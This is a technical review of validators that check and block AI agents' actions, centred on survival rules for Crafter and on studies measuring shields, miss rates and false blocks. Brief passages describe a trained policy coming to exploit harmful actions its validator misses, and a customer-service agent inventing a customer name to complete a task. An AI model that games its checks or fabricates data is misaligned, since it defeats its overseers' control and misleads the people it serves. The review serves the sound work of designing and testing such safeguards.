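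SiLR's conditions prevent most harm but don't guarantee recovery. Even an action that changes nothing gets the verdict SAFE_PROGRESS, and an overload that grew by 5% at each of eight steps would end up 48% larger.

### Adapting the power-grid rule to survival

The rule would fail in Crafter without a change. An overloaded grid can stay as it is while the model selects an action, but a Crafter character gets thirstier with every step, so a rule against greater thirst would forbid even walking to the lake to drink.

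The builder can instead measure how late the character will be. With the trip length *L*, margin *m* and remaining time *T* from the reachability check, the shortfall is

*σ* = max(0, *L* + *m* − *T*).

A character that needs 16 steps to reach the lake, with a margin of two steps and enough water for ten, has a shortfall of 16 + 2 − 10 = 8. After one step towards the lake, the shortfall is still 15 + 2 − 9 = 8, so the validator accepts the move. Standing still raises the shortfall to 16 + 2 − 9 = 9, so the validator rejects it. The 5% allowance should be removed, because it would let a character with a large shortfall waste steps. If a zombie blocks the path, the character may still need to wait or take a detour, and the ranking of dangers has to permit this.

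With several needs, the ban on new violations can itself cause a deadlock. In the earlier example, a lake lies 40 steps to the west, a cow 40 steps to the east, and both water and food will run out in 50 steps. After five steps west, the character is 45 steps from the cow and has 45 steps of food left. If it took one more step west, it could no longer reach the cow before its food ran out, so the rule forbids that step. If the character goes east instead, the rule stops it from getting too far from the lake in the same way. The character would have to stay near the middle until both supplies ran out.

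Yet the agent could survive by drinking first and then walking to the cow. It would go without food for about 70 steps and lose two to four health points. Zhou and colleagues checked 689 grid states with two kinds of violation at once and found a route to recovery that satisfied their rule in every one. Such a route is not guaranteed in Crafter. The ban on new violations should therefore cover only what the builder has decided must never be given up, such as a minimum level of health, and the validator should be able to let the agent go hungry for a while to get water.

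### Training a policy behind a validator

If a policy learns by trial and error, designers must also choose whether to run the validator during training, afterwards, or both. Running it during training prevents many fatal mistakes while the policy still performs poorly. Pranger and Könighofer tested this in MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds with hazards, and averaged results over five training runs per setting.

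In one world, the agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. It had a 10% chance of slipping on each slippery tile, and it received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. The researchers trained one agent with a shield whose risk limit was 0.01, one with a limit of 0.001, and one with no shield. Both shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training, so a good score did not mean it was safe.

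In the other world, an opponent tried to catch the agent. The agent lost 1 point if caught and 0.01 for each step. A risk limit of 0 allowed an action only if the agent could still avoid capture whatever the opponent did. With this limit, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding capture. Without a shield, the agent's reward stayed low and the opponent kept catching it.

These shields used exact models that the software generated from the grid worlds. Hand-written rules would let more dangerous actions through. The comparison still shows that an agent can learn its task faster when it doesn't also have to discover every hazard by dying.

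#### Crediting the right action

When the validator replaces an action, the training record has to show which action led to the result. Suppose the policy proposes mining, the validator makes the character drink instead, and the character earns one point for its first drink. If the record credits mining with the point, the policy learns to mine when the character is thirsty.

In Q-learning, a standard method, the program keeps an estimated value for each action in each state and moves it a little towards the latest result. If the value of mining starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and there are no later rewards, one such error raises it to 0.1, and 20 raise it to 0.88. The agent seems to do well as long as the validator keeps correcting it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore describes storing the safe action with the reward it earned, so that the credit goes to the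 action the agent actually took.

This applies to off-policy methods such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that the policy didn't choose. On-policy methods learn only from the policy's own choices, and their calculations use the probability that the policy gave to each one. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), these methods must store the proposed action, which means treating the validator as part of the environment. The builder can penalize every rejected proposal so that the policy doesn't learn that its bad proposals work. Alshiekh and colleagues suggested either doing this or giving the rejected action the reward of its replacement. With the second option, the policy never has to learn to avoid the rejected action, which is harmless only if the validator stays on.

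#### What happens when the validator is removed

Scarbro and colleagues write that a builder may discard a shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy. Several experiments suggest that this is dangerous. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents trained with a shield performed worse after it was removed than agents trained without one, and broke the safety rules more often. The agents trained without a shield had encountered dangers that the shielded agents had never needed to avoid. Telling the agent which actions were unsafe reduced the violations when the shield was strict.

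*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) used a safety filter while training simulated agents to reach their goals without colliding. When the researchers removed the filter, agents trained with one common method collided in 98.3% of episodes. A filter can turn many different proposals into the same safe action, so training doesn't teach the policy to choose safe proposals over reckless ones. The researchers then trained the policy to imitate the filter's corrections as well as to earn rewards. This eliminated collisions in the training setting, though they still occurred in 2% to 13% of episodes when 16 agents shared the space.

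The power-grid study found the same dependence in a language model, which learned more from a validator that reported how much danger remained than from one that only accepted or rejected actions. Before training, Qwen3-8B recovered in 77.8% of runs without the validator. Training it with the validator in place lowered this to 73.3% when the reward was based on the validator's verdicts, and to 66.7% when the reward was based on the number of overloaded lines. Recovery improved, to 84.4%, only when the reward also reflected how far each line was overloaded.

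It is safest to use the same validator during and after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a policy trained this way can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) adds that the policy learns to avoid needless corrections because it experiences their effects during training. If the builder adds the validator only after training, the policy may keep proposing forbidden actions, leaving the fallback to make many of the agent's decisions.

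## Testing the validator before relying on it

A validator can miss a danger by accepting a harmful action, or make a false block by rejecting a harmless one. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions it accepts, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it rejects. Both rates are needed to judge a validator, because one that rejects every action has a miss rate of zero and one that accepts every action has a false-block rate of zero.

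Most adjustments to a validator lower either its false-block rate (the share of safe actions it blocks) or its miss rate (the share of dangerous actions it allows) and raise the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates for a gate that checks a coding agent's actions with a language model rather than hand-written rules. Its fast first stage, which leans towards blocking, had a false-block rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. Adding a slower second stage to recheck flagged actions cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 ordinary actions but misses on only 52 real dangerous ones, so the 95% interval for the 17% miss rate runs from about 8% to 30%.

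### Where the correct answers come from

A test case consists of a state, a proposed action and the correct verdict. If the verdict comes from the rule under test, the rule will pass however wrong it is. Suppose a builder's rules wrongly treat lava as a wall. A program that generates tests from those rules would list "accept" as the correct verdict for moving onto lava, and the validator would pass. If somebody later corrected the rule, the test would fail and make the correction look like a mistake.

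Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects and had a language model write tests from the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests, depending on the project, passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and exposed the fault.

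Tests written from a description of what the program should do are less likely to repeat its faults. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), a small study of ten real bugs, language models wrote expected results from such descriptions without seeing the code. These results agreed more with the requirements than with the program. Scores can repeat faults too. One of the measures in *SAGE* uses the gate's own rules, so it can't reveal a mistake in them.

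In Crafter, the builder can get many of the correct answers for testing the validator by carrying out the action and watching what happens. For a robot, those answers have to come from measurements or from a person who has not read the rules.

### A model test with 9,930 commands

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a checker for shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs on a computer. The test used 9,930 commands for 482 tools. A fifth of them (1,986) were valid commands from a human-written collection. Althoubi altered commands to make the rest, which were invalid and fell into four equal groups: those that named a program that did not exist, those that broke the shell's grammar, those that used a long option the tool did not have, and those that used a short option it did not have.

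Before a command runs, the checker uses the shell to check the command's syntax, looks for the program, and compares each option with a list taken from the tool's help pages. If it can't extract a list for a tool, it accepts the tool's options without checking them.

| Configuration | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Program check only | 25.5% | 0% |
| Grammar and program checks | 50.0% | 0% |
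| Those two plus long options only | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| All three checks | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, abstaining on ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The grammar and program checks are exact because they test the property that makes such a command invalid. They caught every grammar and program error, which together made up half of all errors, and blocked no valid commands. The option check caused all 198 false blocks, each time because the extracted list lacked an option that the tool accepted. Many of these blocks involved a single dash followed by several letters, which may be one option or several combined. Having the check abstain in these cases removed 59 false blocks.

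Abstaining did not make the checker miss any planted errors in this test, because none were of the kind it abstains on. A real agent could make such errors, and the checker would let them through. The catch rate is also less independent than it seems, because the exact checks use the same tools that Althoubi used to confirm the errors, and the option errors were options missing from a list drawn from the same help pages. The false-block rate is better evidence, since people had written the valid commands for other purposes.

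Althoubi also tested 640 edits to program files, specifying the correct result of each edit before applying it. Althoubi could therefore count silent failures, in which an edit changes the wrong place and raises no error. When a file had shifted by one line, edits addressed by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the code they were replacing failed with an error instead, provided the program applying them refused ambiguous matches.

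### What carries over to survival rules

The most useful part of this design is deciding the correct answer before running the validator. Reporting exact and uncertain checks separately is also worth copying, because the builder can then see which rule causes the false blocks. In Crafter, the check for a pickaxe is exact if the validator reads the inventory correctly, while a rule about an approaching zombie depends on a prediction of where the zombie will go.

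Crafter's interaction command acts on whatever is in front of the character, much as a line number in an edit refers to whatever text is on that line. If the policy also names its intended target, such as a zombie, the validator can reject the command when the character is facing a plant.

But Althoubi tested whether commands were valid, not whether they were harmful. A command that deletes the wrong folder can pass all three checks, just as mining iron can pass every precondition check while the lake goes out of the agent's reach. Althoubi suggests blocking commands only when they fail the exact checks, and warning about suspicious options. That works when errors are usually recoverable, but an agent that ignores a warning about lava can die.

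The test also assumes that the agent makes mistakes without trying to get round the validator. A policy trained behind the validator can break this assumption without being hostile. If the rules miss a harmful action that earns a reward, training will make the policy choose that action more often. The miss rate measured on a fixed set of cases will then be lower than the actual rate.

### When danger is rare

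Four-fifths of Althoubi's commands were invalid, so 97.5% of the full checker's rejections were correct. Most agents propose dangerous actions far less often. Suppose 1% of 10,000 proposed actions are dangerous and a validator has the full checker's error rates:

- Of the 100 dangerous actions, it catches about 96 and misses 4.
- Of the 9,900 harmless actions, it blocks 990.

Only 96 of its 1,086 rejections, or about 9%, are correct. In general, if π is the share of actions that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the validator catches, and *q* its false-block rate, the share of rejections that are correct (the precision) is

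π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*q*).

| Dangerous share of actions | Correct rejections at 10% false blocks | Correct rejections at 7% false blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| 10% | 52% | 60% |
| 1% | 9% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

When few proposed actions are dangerous, a validator needs a very low false-alarm rate for even half of its rejections to be correct. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about predicting violent crime, shows that at a base rate of 1%, the catch rate must be 99 times the false-alarm rate for half the flags to be correct. If 1% of proposed actions were dangerous, a validator that catches 95.8% of them would therefore have to block fewer than 1% of harmless actions. The base rate also changes with the policy. If a better policy proposes fewer dangerous actions, a smaller share of the same validator's rejections will be correct. It therefore helps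 to report precision, the share of rejections that are correct, over a range of plausible base rates, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends.

A validator with low precision can still be useful. In the example, a rejected action is almost nine times as likely to be dangerous as an average one. The fixed-rule guard in *StepShield* (2026) did much worse. It caught 86% of rogue behaviour but also flagged 78% of harmless behaviour. With a base rate of 8.1% for rogue behaviour, only 8.9% of its alerts were correct, hardly better than choosing at random.

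The four missed dangers may matter more than the 990 false blocks. If every missed danger were fatal and the errors were independent, the chance of surviving a full Crafter game of 10,000 steps would be (1 − 0.01 × 0.042)^10,000, or about 1.5%. For a 90% chance of survival, the validator could miss no more than about one in 950 dangerous actions.

A builder who knows roughly how much harm each error does can compare two settings. With the final error rates of Anthropic's gate, the same 10,000 actions would give 17 misses and about 40 false blocks. That is 13 more misses and about 950 fewer false blocks than in the example, so the change is an improvement only if a miss does less harm than about 73 false blocks. In Crafter, a false block may waste one step and a miss may end the game, so the validator with 990 false blocks could still be the better choice.

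### Testing each rule with labelled cases

The builder should write and label several cases for each rule before running the validator. The labels need to account for any safety margin, or the test will count blocks caused by the margin as false blocks. The cases below test the reachability check for water with a margin of two steps. Mining and drinking each take one step.

| Steps of water left | Moves to the lake | Proposed action | Correct verdict |
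|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 17 | Mine iron | Accept |
| 20 | 17 | Mine iron | Reject |
| 21 | 18 | Mine iron | Reject |
| 20 | 17 | Step towards the lake | Accept |
| 21 | 17 | Mine iron while already carrying five pieces | Accept |
| 3 | 0 | Drink | Accept |

The last case exposes a fault in the reachability check as written earlier. That check requires *n*(*a*) + *L* + *m* ≤ *T*. Drinking takes one step, the check then allows one more step for another drink, and the margin is two. The total is four, but the character has only three steps of water, so the validator forbids it to drink. A character that set off with 20 steps of water and 17 moves to go would pass the check at every step and reach the lake with exactly three steps left. The remedy is to compare *L* + *m* with the water left after the action, by changing the last line of the code to:

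```
return moves + 1 + margin <= steps_of_water(after)
```

This gives the same verdicts for mining and walking but counts the water that the character has just drunk.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets a strict standard for such cases. Its program turns a user's corrections to a coding agent, such as "clean up temporary files", into rules and, where possible, automatic checks. Before the program activates a check, a language model writes three to nine test cases, including examples that follow the rule, break it and fall outside it. A second call to a language model labels the cases without seeing the expected answers. The program activates the check only if both these labels and the check's judgments match the expected answers in every case. After a failure, it can revise the check up to three times. If no revision succeeds, a clear rule stays in the agent's instructions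 as advice, and an ambiguous one stays inactive.

In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues gave the program 12 checkable rules. It produced checks for 11 of them. Eight passed all their cases, and the other three failed one case each. Because the checks gave the expected answer in 98.3% of the 176 cases, an average score alone would have hidden these faults. The test still depends on the labels being correct. In the main experiments, the same model, GPT-6 Luna, both wrote and reviewed the checks, so it could have misread a rule the same way twice. Survival labels are safer if they come from the game or from a second person.

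### Changing one detail at a time

Some tests need no labels. For example, the builder can keep mining as the proposed action and lower only the water level in one state, from full to nearly empty. The validator's verdict should change at most once, from accept to reject. If it changes back as the water falls further, the rule has a fault. The same test works for health and for the distance to the lake.

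The builder can also change details that should not matter, such as the amount of iron the character carries or the colour of an object, and check that the verdict stays the same. Reversing the map from left to right is another good test, but turning it by 90 degrees is not, because Crafter's view is wider than it is tall. If a verdict changes unexpectedly, the builder should check whether the detail is irrelevant before changing the rule. For example, a cow can matter if it stands in a narrow passage and blocks the way to the lake.

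### Checking every state in a small world

Hand-picked cases can miss combinations that nobody thought of. In a small enough world, a program can test every action in every state. The corridor used earlier has seven recoverable states, with 20 possible actions between them. Twelve of these actions keep the character recoverable and eight do not. The table compares the reachability check with threshold rules, which allow the character only to move towards the lake or stay there when its water is at or below a given level.

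| Rule | Missed dangers, out of 8 | False blocks, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of one unit | 6 | 0 |
| Threshold of two units | 3 | 1 |
| Threshold of three units | 0 | 5 |
| Reachability check, no margin | 0 | 0 |

The same search can find deadlocks. Adding a margin of one unit to the reachability check creates two of them. One is two cells from the lake with two units of water, and the other is three cells away with three units. The character could survive from either by walking straight to the lake. A character that starts at the lake and follows the rules never reaches these states, so they matter only if a game begins in one or something else puts the character there.

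Pranger and Könighofer's software calculates the risk of every action in every state of a world with chance events or opponents, and a builder could check hand-written rules against those figures. The software has to list every state, so it only works for small worlds. Crafter is too large, but a builder can test a patch of ground with one lake, one cow and one zombie.

### Replaying recorded deaths

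The builder next runs the validator over records of games that ended in death. For each death, the builder notes when the first correct rejection comes and whether the character could still have survived at that point. If a character dies of thirst at step 338, a rejection at step 337 counts as a catch in a simple tally but would not have saved the character. The replay should also include games in which the character survived, to find false blocks.

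A replay can't show how the game would have gone after the rejection, since the policy might have proposed something equally dangerous. It can also make rules look better than they are if the builder wrote them in response to those same deaths. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber avoids this problem when testing a model-based guard for its customer-service and other agents. Uber keeps the examples that prompt a change separate from those that test it, and puts near-duplicates in the same group. In Crafter, all the records from one game should go into the same group.

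### Comparing games with the validator on, off and in log-only mode

In log-only mode, the validator judges every action but blocks nothing. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes this mode for rules that control agents' use of software tools on Amazon's cloud service. The service counts how often each rule would have changed a decision. The builder can then switch the rule on, and return it to log-only mode if it causes trouble. AWS treats a sustained count of zero as a sign that the rule won't block current traffic. For a survival rule, zero may mean that the danger hasn't come up, so the builder still needs to test the rule on cases where it should block an action.

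Pal and colleagues run new rules in this mode first, then enforce them on a limited share of traffic before full use. They warn against treating every disagreement between the new and current rules as an error, because either could be wrong. In Crafter, the builder can investigate a logged rejection by replaying the game to that step, taking the rejected action, and letting a cautious policy continue from there. If the policy survives, the rejection was probably a false block. If it dies, the builder still has to check whether a better policy could have survived.

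To measure the validator's effect on survival, the builder runs the same seeds with it on, off and in log-only mode. If the policy makes no random choices of its own, the off and log-only games should be identical. Any difference means the validator is affecting the game, for example by drawing extra pictures at night. The most informative games are those in which the character dies only with the validator on, because a rule or the fallback action may have caused the death.

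A Crafter test should record achievements, rejections and the use of fallback actions as well as deaths, because an agent can survive without making progress. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a shield against collisions made robots move back and forth until time ran out. Adding a requirement to avoid such loops raised the number of successful runs.

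Test results also depend on the policy being checked. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) tests each shield with a greedy agent that ignores safety, a timid one that prefers safe choices, and one that acts at random. Almost any validator will look good with the timid agent. Testing with the greedy agent shows whether the rules stop a policy that keeps heading for danger.

A small number of games can make the validator look more reliable than it is. If the character survives all 30 games with the validator on, the true death rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 games without a death.

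## What validators have achieved in experiments

None of the experiments in this section measured how long hand-written rules keep an agent alive. They measured the actions an agent could carry out, the tasks it finished or the rewards it earned, and in several of them a program or a language model wrote the rules. The MiniGridSafe worlds with lava and a pursuer are closer to a test of survival, but software built their shields from exact models. Anyone building a survival validator therefore has to infer what it is likely to achieve from related cases.

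### Hand-written rules for household tasks

*SAGE* is the closest match in construction because people wrote its rules and ordinary code applies them. As its gate reads a plan, it tracks where the agent has arrived, what the agent has found and is holding, which containers are open and which appliances are on. The agent can pick up an object only if it has found it and its hands are free, and it can put something into a fridge only after opening the door. When a step breaks a rule, the gate reports the reason, and a language model rewrites the rest of that part of the plan.

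The researchers compared the full SAGE system with two simpler planners on 38 tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulated home. They used five freely downloadable language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The simulator accepted 71% of the steps in SAGE's plans, compared with 60% for a planner that wrote the whole plan in one call and 63% for a planner that first split the task into parts. Acceptance was measured by the simulator, so a mistake in the gate's rules could not inflate these figures.

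The comparison favours SAGE in another way, because its memory held worked plans for tasks in the test and the other planners had no memory. The gate probably accounts for only part of the gain. Failures from broken preconditions fell from 4.5% with the one-call planner to 0.27% with SAGE, or about four points, while the total gain was eleven points. The gate's share may be larger than four points, because one impossible step can also spoil the steps after it.

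A second test comes closer to isolating the gate. The researchers added it to four planners and measured the change in the share of steps that the simulator accepted:

| Planner | Gain from adding the gate |
|---|---|
| One call | 10.7 points |
| One call with written reasoning first | 8.1 points |
| Task split into parts | 4.1 points |
| SAGE, which already checks its plans | 1.6 points |

Only the first gain is too large to attribute to chance. The pattern is plausible because a planner that already organises its work proposes fewer impossible steps for a gate to block. Across four models, the gate blocked 206 actions in this test, and the system repaired the plan each time, so the gains come from blocking and repair together.

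The benefit shrank further on VirtualHome, a household benchmark with its own scoring program. Over 305 tasks, the gate raised the share of executable plans by about 3.7 percentage points for the two smallest models and lowered it by 1.5 points for a model with 14 billion parameters. The gate did not change how often plans reached their goals. It can check whether the agent is able to open the fridge, for example, but has no rule about whether the task requires anything from it.

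The checks take very little time. On a small computer of the kind that robots carry, the gate took a median of 0.008 milliseconds per plan and at most 0.017. A survival validator for Crafter would be slower, since a reachability check has to search for a path, but still far quicker than a call to a language model. SAGE as a whole takes much more computation because its planning uses about seven times as many tokens as a single call.

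The paper describes the blocked actions as unsafe, and some of them might be on a real robot. Its example is an agent that reaches for a potato while the fridge is closed. Nothing in the simulated home can starve, burn or run out of power, so these results cover only the first of the validator's two tests, whether an action can work.

### Failed actions in Minecraft

Gokhale and colleagues tested LogicGuard on a longer task, mining a diamond in Minecraft, with five runs per method. GPT-4.1 chose the actions, of which 23% failed without LogicGuard and 4.5% failed with it. The checker rejected another 15% before the agent could try them. With LogicGuard, the agent found a diamond in all five runs instead of four, and took 35.8 actions on average instead of 45.5. The one extra success could easily be luck, but the drop in failed actions is less likely to be, because each run contains dozens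 of actions.

In this study, "safety" means avoiding failed or illegal actions, such as mining a diamond without an iron pickaxe. The researchers wrote the 30 statements about the world that the rules could use, including "the agent has a log" and "the agent is near a furnace". None of the 30 mentions health, food or enemies, so the system could not express a rule about starvation. A second language model, o3-mini, wrote the rules from records of earlier runs, and the agent with the results above had no hand-written rules.

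One comparison did involve hand-written rules, which alone did not make the agent useful. SayCan is a planner in which a language model ranks the actions that pass a feasibility filter. Gokhale and colleagues gave it 19 hand-written rules about what is legal, for example that crafting a furnace takes eight pieces of cobblestone. In five runs, it never made even a wooden tool, because it kept exploring, which is always legal. After the researchers added 15 rules from the language model, SayCan found a diamond in every run.

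Thirteen of those 15 rules name the one action the agent must take next. For example, if it has logs but no planks, it must make planks. Together these 13 rules give the steps for completing the task, so they function more like a policy than a validator. The 19 legality rules are much closer to what a validator contains. They kept SayCan from doing anything impossible but did not help it make progress on the task.

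On 100 household tasks, LogicGuard raised the completion rate from 47% to 72%, but some of this gain might have come from retries alone. When a task failed, the second model studied the failed run and wrote new rules, and the agent then tried the task again, for up to two rounds. The 47% figure does not include any second attempts, and Gokhale and colleagues give no result for retries without new rules.

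### Rules taken from expert runs

*OntoGuard* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to extract rules from records of expert play in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science with 30 kinds of task, from finding an animal to breeding plants. The program produces two sets of rules. Order rules list the actions that must come before another action. The program finds them by checking the five steps before each action in the records and keeping those that appear often enough. Physical rules state what can be done with each object and what must be true first. A language model fills gaps in the physical rules from ConceptNet, a public database of common knowledge.

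GPT-4 proposes the actions. If a proposal breaks a rule, the program explains the violation and GPT-4 tries again. If GPT-4 has no attempts left, the run fails.

The system scored 89.56 out of 100, against 85.91 for DGAP, the best competing system, which guides a language model with a learned scoring network. It beat DGAP on 18 kinds of task, tied on eight and lost on four. More than a third of the overall gain came from one kind of task, identifying the stages of an animal's life, which has only four test cases. The scores are also the best of three runs, which overstates the typical performance of a system whose results vary. On four kinds of task for which Liu and colleagues report averages instead, the system succeeded in 85.8% of runs and DGAP in 82.6%.

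The researchers then removed each set of rules in turn. The first column of scores below is the average over all 30 kinds of task, calculated from their results.

| Rules in force | All tasks | Breed known plants | Build a circuit | Find the longest-lived animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets | 89.6 | 96.3 | 88.9 | 91.6 |
| Physical rules only | 84.0 | 82.0 | 92.8 | 98.5 |
| Order rules only | 85.0 | 85.5 | 91.5 | 94.0 |
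| Neither | 78.7 | 75.0 | 95.2 | 96.0 |

The rules added about 11 points on average. This gain is substantial but much smaller than the system's lead over ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting that scored 36.4 with the same language model. Without either set of rules, the system still scored more than twice as much as ReAct, so most of that lead must have come from something else.

In the last two columns, the rules made performance worse. An expert needs about seven steps to find the longest-lived animal and about 130 to breed the plants. In a task as long as plant breeding, an action taken too early can ruin the experiment, and the rules about order prevent that. A short task has less progress to lose, and the rules mostly block shortcuts that the experts happened not to use. Liu and colleagues call this a conservative bias. The averaged results show the same problem in testing which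 materials conduct electricity. Many wirings work, but the rules seem to allow only the usual one. ReAct succeeded in 88% of runs, compared with 78% for the system with rules.

Another experiment tested the checker by itself on 200 valid actions from expert runs and 200 invalid ones from ReAct's failures. The checker blocked 15.5% of the valid actions and let through about three of the invalid ones. GPT-4, judging the same actions without the rules, blocked 6% of the valid actions but let through about 58 of the invalid ones.

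The false-block rate of 15.5% may be optimistic because both the rules and the valid actions used to test them came from expert play. The checker will probably wrongly block an agent more often if it learns to play differently from the experts.

Another experiment shows that running without execution errors is a poor measure of whether a program reaches its goal. Liu and colleagues gradually removed the expert records until the program had only the rules from ConceptNet. The share of runs without an execution error fell only from 92% to 91%, but the share that reached the goal fell from 85.8% to 57.3%.

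### Enforcing and blocking a trained policy's actions

The systems described so far check language models. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) applies rules to trained networks that play Pac-Man and drive a simulated car. Its method, LEGIBLE, gets its first rules from the policy itself by recording 600 games and looking for short conditions that predict what the policy does or avoids. One such rule is that Pac-Man doesn't go north when there is a wall and no food in that direction.

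A person then supplies a symmetry, such as that whatever holds for north also holds for east, south and west. The program uses it to turn the rule about north into four rules. If the policy learned to avoid walls to the north but still bumps into walls to the east, the new rules correct it. The person has to supply only a little information, of a kind that people find easy to get right. The symmetry still needs checking in each game, because a quarter turn, for example, would not suit Crafter's oblong view.

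During play, positive rules force the agent to take an action and negative rules block one. The table shows the average reward in four of the 11 test environments.

| Environment | Policy alone | Policy trained twice as long | Policy with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small level | 1,023.6 | 1,018.4 | 1,268.9 |
| Pac-Man, original level | 1,590.5 | 1,552.4 | 2,013.6 |
| Driving, highway-fast | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
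| Driving, intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

The rules raised the average reward in all 11 environments, and raised it more than doubling the training did. But when Tappler and colleagues tested each family of related rules separately, only 5% to 16% of the families, depending on the environment, produced a significant improvement. They then combined between two and six families that worked well together. At the significance threshold they used, chance alone could produce a few apparent successes in every hundred tests, so the 5% success rate on the ordinary highway is weak evidence for the rules there.

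Reward is an indirect measure of survival. In Pac-Man, the agent gains 500 points for completing a level and loses 500 for running into a ghost. The published averages don't show whether the gain of 245 points in the small level came from the rules turning about one fatal collision in four into a win, or from the agent wasting fewer steps and eating more.

A survival validator should also not copy LEGIBLE's rule order or its random fallback. If the positive rules agree on a single action, LEGIBLE carries it out without checking the negative rules. If the negative rules block every action, it picks one at random. Both choices are harmless when the goal is a higher score, but next to lava the negative rules have to come first, and a random move is about the worst fallback.

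### What checking costs when the agent cannot recover

Even when a validator works perfectly, the agent can fail to get anything done. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 2,970 simulated customer service conversations for an airline and a shop. Written rules required the agents to check the customer's identity before changing anything, get confirmation before an irreversible step, and never make up data such as a customer number. A program later checked each conversation for violations.

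One experiment compared an agent that acted directly with one that had a planner and a verifier. The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, which included the written rules, so the experiment did not test rules written in code. The verifier could reject an action up to three times in a row, after which the system let the last proposal through.

| Model and setting | Completed, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed without a violation, no verifier | Completed without a violation, with verifier |
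|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The verifier hardly changed how many tasks the agents completed, and it rarely turned a rule-breaking completion into a rule-following one. The highest rate of rule-following completions, 5.3%, came from a version whose verifier had only general instructions, not the full rules.

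Sah and colleagues attribute this to a gap between spotting violations and recovering from them. They calculate that in the shop the verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden proposals, after which the agent could not find a permitted alternative. That figure is hard to reconcile with their own audit, which found made-up data in 93.7% of this model's conversations in the shop. Yet the verifier with the full rules intervened in at most 157 of the 345 conversations it monitored. The limit on rejections cannot explain the leaks, since only 28 conversations in the whole study reached it, so the verifier must have missed most of the made-up data.

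In one case, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share personal details. The agent, which had no verifier in this run, looked up the invented name "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted the name, and the agent completed the task. A language model that reads only the text of such a call would probably not flag it, because the call looks normal.

Ordinary code could catch made-up names and numbers by checking whether each one had appeared earlier in the conversation or in the result of an earlier call. Sah and colleagues proposed such a check but did not test it. It would be a precondition check, and SAGE's timings suggest that it would take almost no time.

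Conversations with the verifier they did test used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as those without it. The title calls this a tax on verification, but part of the increase came from a planner added with the verifier. No version had the planner alone, so the verifier's share is unknown.

Sah and colleagues also examined how success depends on the number of turns allowed. Checking slowed the agents down at first. After five turns, GPT-OSS-20B had completed 16.0% of the airline tasks without the verifier and 9.3% with it, but by turn 15 the two rates were almost equal. In separate runs in the shop, raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 increased success only from 3.2% to 5.2%. Raising it to 80 brought no further gain, and rule-following success stayed close to zero throughout. These experiments varied the number of turns allowed, not the length of the tasks, so they can't show whether checking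 hinders agents more in longer tasks.

The power-grid agents in SiLR recovered after every rejection, under a rule that accepted partial progress. The two models in the customer-service study were small and completed fewer than a third of their tasks even when nothing blocked their actions, so a stronger policy would probably recover more often. A survival validator with a fallback action would not depend on the policy to recover.

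### Stating the rules or enforcing them

A builder could skip the validator and simply write the survival rules into the language model's prompt. Two studies bear on whether that works.

Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents*, tested four versions of the Qwen3 model in three simple maze games. In some runs, the prompt included a causal model of the game that a language model had produced from the game's code. The causal model was a structured list of what each action does, what happens when two objects meet, and how the game ends. They report that including it raised the win rate of the largest version, which has 8 billion parameters, by about 5%.

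The figure is a relative gain in the win rate, which rose from 41.1% to 43.3%, or from 74 wins to 78 in 180 games. With the causal model, the next largest version fell from 61 wins to 52. The average win rate across all four versions barely changed, from 24.6% to 25.0%. Letting the models reason before answering had a far larger effect, raising the average from 7.8% to 43.3%.

This is limited evidence because the prompt already described each game in plain words, so the causal model partly repeated it. The mazes also contained no enemies or hazards, which a survival rule would cover. Jiwatode and colleagues point out that the models may not have used the extra information. A validator avoids this problem because its verdict takes effect whether or not the policy uses it.

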